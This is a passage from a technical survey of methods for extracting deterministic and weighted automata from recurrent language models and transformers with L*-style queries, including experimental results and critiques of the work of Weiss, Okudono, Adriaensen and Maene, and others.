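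## Language models, weighted automata and transformers

The extraction procedure needs a network that accepts or rejects each word and carries a vector from one symbol to the next. Language models output probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting, and some other networks output a single real number. Transformers can classify words but don't carry a vector from symbol to symbol.

### Turning a language model into an acceptor

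After each symbol, a recurrent language model gives a probability to every possible next symbol and to an end marker. Its training data contain only words of the language, so nobody has to supply rejected words. Weiss and colleagues turn such a model into an acceptor by choosing a threshold t. The acceptor accepts a word w = w₁…wₙ if

- P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁…wᵢ) ≥ t for every i from 0 to n − 1, and
- P(end | w) ≥ t.

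The first condition applies to every prefix, but an acceptor classifies a word by its last hidden state alone. Weiss and colleagues therefore add an artificial rejecting state v, which the acceptor enters as soon as a symbol is too improbable and never leaves. If g is the model's update function, the acceptor's is

g′(h, σ) = v if h = v or P(σ | h) < t, and g(h, σ) otherwise.

v can be any vector that the network can't produce. For GRUs and LSTMs, Weiss and colleagues suggest setting every coordinate to 2, because at least some coordinates of their state vectors always stay between −1 and 1. The extraction procedure then works on the new acceptor without further changes.

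This choice of v could weaken the first split, though. Suppose a GRU starts from the zero vector and the first conflict is between that vector and v. The procedure then cuts ten coordinates at 1, halfway between 0 and 2. All the GRU's hidden states lie below 1 in every coordinate, so they stay in one cell. Saving the ten-coordinate split for the first conflict between two of the GRU's hidden states would avoid this.

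The threshold needs tuning, since changing t changes the accepted language. The LSTM for aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's) was a language model of this kind. Weiss and colleagues trained it on 5,000 words with an average length of 50 and set t to 0.1. If n had been uniform between 1 and 49, an accurate model would give b a probability of 1/49 after the first a, and the acceptor would reject ab. They don't report the distribution of lengths, but the threshold evidently suited their network, since the extraction reached n = 20.

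### Three kinds of brackets

The GRU for three kinds of brackets was also a language model. Its language consists of correctly nested words with the brackets (), {} and [], in which the letters a, b and c can appear anywhere. Weiss and colleagues trained it on 50,000 such words of 1 to 100 symbols. For the extraction, they used t = 0.01, an initial split depth of 10 and a limit of 400 seconds.

The parallel exploration found 32 counterexamples. The first six included {}, [}, (()), ({}) and ([]). The network rejects [} but accepts the others, and L* learned a new way to nest brackets from each of those. The teacher would also have tested words sampled from the model before accepting a hypothesis, but the exploration refuted every hypothesis first.

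The 24th hypothesis, the last before L* began to record the network's irregularities, came after 128 seconds. It handles many but not all nestings up to three deep. It accepts {([])}(), for example, but not ({()}). It also rejects the empty word, as the network does, probably because every training word had at least one symbol, so the end marker never came first.

The next counterexample, `[([])]`, led to a much larger DFA, which Weiss and colleagues used to locate an error in the network. One of the shortest words leading to a new accepting state is `[ ( [ a ] ] )`, which the GRU accepts even though its brackets close in the wrong order. A letter should leave the state unchanged, but in this DFA the letter `a` leads to a different state, so the network's mistake seems to begin there. A DFA that no longer describes the intended language can therefore still be used to find where the network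 departs from it.

The orderly part of such a sequence is useful on its own. Weiss and colleagues report that Yellin and Weiss (2021) extracted sequences of DFAs from language models in this way and used them to infer context-free grammars, which can describe nesting of unlimited depth.

### Sampling words from the model itself

Random sampling did so badly on the balanced-parentheses classifiers because uniformly random words are rarely balanced. Words drawn from a language model's probabilities are usually well nested, so the model is a better sampler. Weiss and colleagues tested this on the three-bracket GRU by replacing the exploration with words of up to 100 symbols sampled from the model.

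In under a second, the sampler found a 57-symbol counterexample with brackets nested up to four deep in several combinations. L* then spent the rest of the 400 seconds updating its table and never reached a second equivalence query. With nine symbols in the alphabet, the prefixes of this word alone require 523 rows. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the word also exposed many of the network's errors at once, so that L* had to start building a large DFA immediately.

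Limiting the samples to ten symbols worked better. L* produced 23 DFAs, and every equivalence query took less than six seconds. But these DFAs resembled the bracket language less clearly, and the last one accepts `] ] ] }`, which the network rejects.

Only three of the 23 sampled counterexamples were words that the network rejects. A sampler that draws probable words is good at finding words that the hypothesis wrongly rejects, but it rarely draws ones the hypothesis wrongly accepts. The parallel exploration doesn't have this bias, because it follows every symbol from each cell it processes, however improbable. Its third counterexample was [}, a word the network rejects.

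### Keeping the probabilities

Applying a threshold to a language model's probabilities discards most of what the model has learned. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) keep the probabilities in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* by extracting a deterministic automaton in which each state has its own next-symbol distribution. The original L* can't do this because it would need a new state for every distribution, and a network can produce any number of them.

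Their version of L* treats two probabilities as equal if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. This complicates the construction of states because, with a tolerance of 0.05, 0.30 counts as equal to 0.35 and 0.35 as equal to 0.40, but 0.30 and 0.40 count as different. The algorithm therefore groups the rows of its table so that all the rows in a group are within the tolerance of one another. It answers equivalence queries by sampling words from the network and the hypothesis, and does not use the hidden states.

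### From cells to configurations

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, do use the hidden states. Their networks assign each word a real number, and they extract a weighted finite automaton. Such an automaton with n states consists of an initial vector α and a final vector β, each with n entries, and an n × n matrix A_σ for each symbol σ. After the word σ₁…σₖ, its configuration is the row vector

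x = αA_σ₁…A_σₖ,

and its output is x · β. A DFA is in one state at a time, whereas a weighted automaton spreads weight over all its states.

A weighted automaton with two states can produce infinitely many configurations and outputs, which no finite set of cells could match exactly. One example has α = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1). Reading a moves half of the first state's weight to the second state, and reading b changes nothing. After k a's, the configuration is (2⁻ᵏ, 1 − 2⁻ᵏ), so the output is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

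Okudono and colleagues learn such automata with Balle and Mohri's weighted version of L*. Its table contains real numbers and is closed if the row of every extended prefix is a linear combination of the main rows. Because a network's outputs are noisy, the algorithm ignores small deviations from this condition.

For equivalence queries, a function p takes the place of the partition. It predicts the automaton's configuration from the network's hidden state. The teacher learns p by regression from the words it has already examined, and searches for a counterexample as follows:

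1. Take the word h with the highest priority from a queue, which at first contains only the empty word. If the queue is empty, accept the hypothesis.
2. If the outputs of the network and the hypothesis on h differ by at least the error tolerance e, return h as a counterexample.
3. Look for an earlier word h′ whose predicted configuration is close to the one predicted for h but not to the true configuration of h′. If there is one, learn p again from all the words examined so far, including h.
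4. Count the examined words, including h, whose predicted configurations are close to that of h. If there are more than M, the region is well explored, so go back to step 1 without extending h.
5. Otherwise, add h followed by each symbol to the queue. The priority of these new words is the distance from the configuration predicted for h to the nearest one predicted for another examined word, so the search favours regions it has hardly visited. Then go back to step 1.

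Two configurations x and y are close if

Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/n.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the outputs of close configurations differ by less than e. In the two-state example with e = 0.05, configurations are close if their second entries differ by less than 0.035, so all configurations reached after five or more a's are close to one another. If p predicts them well, the search examines only a limited number of these words before it stops exploring the region.

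Under the test in step 3, a wrong prediction for h triggers relearning only if there was an earlier error near h. This saves time and prevents a single outlier from distorting p.

### How the regression differs from the partition

Okudono and colleagues describe their method as a weighted extension of Weiss and colleagues' method, from which they took the idea for the test in step 3. In their view, the partition also amounts to a function p that sends each hidden state to a DFA state. A DFA's configuration is just its current state, so both methods map hidden states to configurations.

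The analogy leaves out the separating suffix, which shows whether the hypothesis or the partition is wrong. Okudono and colleagues have no such test. They treat the hypothesis's configurations as the correct targets for the regression and find an error only when the search reaches a word on which the outputs differ. They must also relearn p for each new hypothesis because the configurations change with it, whereas a partition carries over to the next hypothesis.

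The search may also never end, because the predicted configurations can be so scattered that no region ever counts as well explored. The parallel exploration does end, since it has only finitely many cells to visit. Okudono and colleagues therefore accept the hypothesis once the next word in the queue has more than 20 symbols, the maximum length in the training data.

### Accuracy of the weighted automata

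To test the method, Okudono and colleagues generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, 4 to 15 symbols and outputs between 0 and 1. They trained a two-layer LSTM on 9,000 words from each. For comparison, they also answered equivalence queries by plain breadth-first search, going a fixed number of words beyond the last counterexample. Each extraction had a limit of 10,000 seconds. These are the averages for networks trained on uniformly random words:

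| Equivalence query | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 |
| Regression, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 |
| Breadth-first, 500 words | 15.9 | 1,778 |
| Breadth-first, 1,000 words | 8.92 | 3,107 |
| Breadth-first, 2,000 words | 6.04 | 4,110 |
| Breadth-first, 3,000 words | 5.25 | 5,078 |
| Breadth-first, 5,000 words | 4.21 | 6,549 |

An error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.02, so the extracted automata were accurate. Breadth-first search did slightly better in about the same time, so using the hidden states brought no advantage here.

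Okudono and colleagues then trained networks on words in which a letter never returns once another has followed it, so aabccc could occur but aaba could not. They report that regression with M = 2 was the most accurate method overall on these networks. They suggest that a small M keeps the search away from words unlike any in the training data, on which the network's behaviour is arbitrary. The evidence for an advantage is thin, however, because the overall lead must come from one of the eight combinations of alphabet and automaton size, the one with 15 symbols and 20 states. In the other seven, taken together, the error was 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ with M = 2 and 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ with the longest breadth-first search, and the two methods took nearly the same time.

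They also trained a network to output 0 for unbalanced words and 1 − 2⁻ᴺ for balanced words nested N deep. No weighted automaton can represent this function exactly. The extracted automaton handled one level of nesting with M = 5 and two levels with M = 15. Weiss and colleagues reached a depth of eight with their parentheses classifiers, but those networks had an easier task because they only had to accept or reject.

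The clearest practical gain from using a weighted automaton was speed. It took 0.023 milliseconds per word on a CPU, while the network took 30 milliseconds on a GPU, about 1,300 times as long.

The 2025 proposal by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, which has no experiments yet, returns to cells for networks with real-valued outputs. They would build the hypothesis by spectral learning, which factorises a table of the network's outputs, and compare it word by word with an abstraction made of cells. If the two differ on a word and the hypothesis is wrong, the algorithm adds the word's prefixes and suffixes to the table. If only the abstraction is wrong, the algorithm refines its cells. As written, the algorithm checks the network only when the hypothesis and the abstraction differ, so it would miss any error they share. If each cell has a single output, the error tolerance also limits how coarse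 the partition can be. Covering all outputs from 0 to 1 to within 0.05 takes at least ten cells.

### Transformers

A transformer processes all the symbols of a word together, using attention to combine information from different positions, so it has no hidden state to update after each symbol. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) instead partition the vectors computed just before the output layer. A single linear map followed by a softmax turns such a vector into the output, much as a recurrent network's classifier does with a hidden state.

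No function maps this vector and the next symbol to the next vector, so the teacher has to run the transformer on the whole extended word. Unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, the vector also doesn't determine how the network will classify continuations. A transformer could produce the same vector for all rejected words and still classify their continuations correctly, because it can attend to the earlier symbols. In that case, no split could resolve a partition conflict between two rejected words.

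Adriaensen and Maene extract Moore machines, which are like DFAs except that each state's label can come from any finite set, not just accept and reject. L* needs little change, because its table can store these labels instead of 0s and 1s. In their main experiment, the transformers learned to output the current state of the target automaton after each symbol. This training largely removes the problem with the vectors, since different states need different outputs and therefore different vectors.

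They trained three small one-layer transformers for each of seven languages, on words of 32 symbols, and tested them on words of 100. Extraction used an initial split depth of 10 and a limit of 30 seconds. The table gives the transformers' accuracy at the last ten positions of the test words, and the average length up to which they made no mistake. (The maximum is 101 because there is also a start marker.)

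| Language | Accuracy | Length without a mistake | Target machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65% | 59 | 2 of 3 |
| Moves on a line of 2 squares | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Moves on a line of 3 squares | 95% | 77 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced, depth 1 | 99.6% | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced, depth 2 | 100% | 45 | 3 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | 46% | 17 | 2 of 3 |

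Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language, but the task makes this an easy test. If the transformer outputs the correct state after short words, the first column of the L* table already distinguishes all the states. Closing the table then yields the target machine as the first hypothesis, and the teacher only has to accept it. The successful runs therefore provide little evidence about whether the partition can find counterexamples in a transformer.

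The results for words with an odd number of 1s show that it can miss them. In two runs, the teacher accepted the two-state target machine within a quarter of a second, although the transformers lost track of the parity after about 17 symbols on average. Over all three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers at 50% of the tested positions, no better than chance. The third run timed out with a large machine, as did one run for words starting with 1. Adriaensen and Maene attribute such large machines to L*'s intolerance of noise.

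Extraction was more informative when they trained transformers on accepted words only. Test accuracy fell to 0% for the words consisting only of 1s and was 42% for the words starting with 1. In both cases, the extracted machine agreed with the transformer at every tested position and was the target machine without its permanent rejecting state. No prefix of an accepted word enters that state, so the training data contained no examples of it. The two languages of moves on a line have no such state, and extraction recovered their target machines every time. For balanced words of depth 2, all three extractions timed out. Weiss and colleagues also train their language models on accepted words alone, but they add the rejecting state by hand.

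Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's output vectors, then extracted a DFA from that network with the method of Weiss and colleagues. The DFA agreed with the transformer on 95–100% of words for the languages the transformer had learned, and on 69–76% for four languages it had not learned. Adriaensen and Maene object that the states of such a DFA correspond to those of the intermediate network and not to anything in the transformer.

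A published result on the parity language suggests a further problem. The intermediate network agreed with the transformer on 50% of words, but the DFA extracted from it agreed with the transformer on 99.6%, so the DFA must have disagreed with the network on about half the words. The transformer may have given nearly every word the same answer, and the extraction may have stopped at a trivial DFA that happened to give that answer too.

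Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrent network that keeps a running weighted average. The weights depend on the word's last symbol, so the average for one word can't be reused once another symbol follows. In their model, which has no position information, keeping a separate average for each possible last symbol would solve this and give a hidden state that could be partitioned. They instead use spectral learning, without a partition or equivalence queries. Their method tabulates the network's output for every prefix-suffix pair up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already 2.5 billion two-token prefixes. They haven't yet applied the method to a real transformer.
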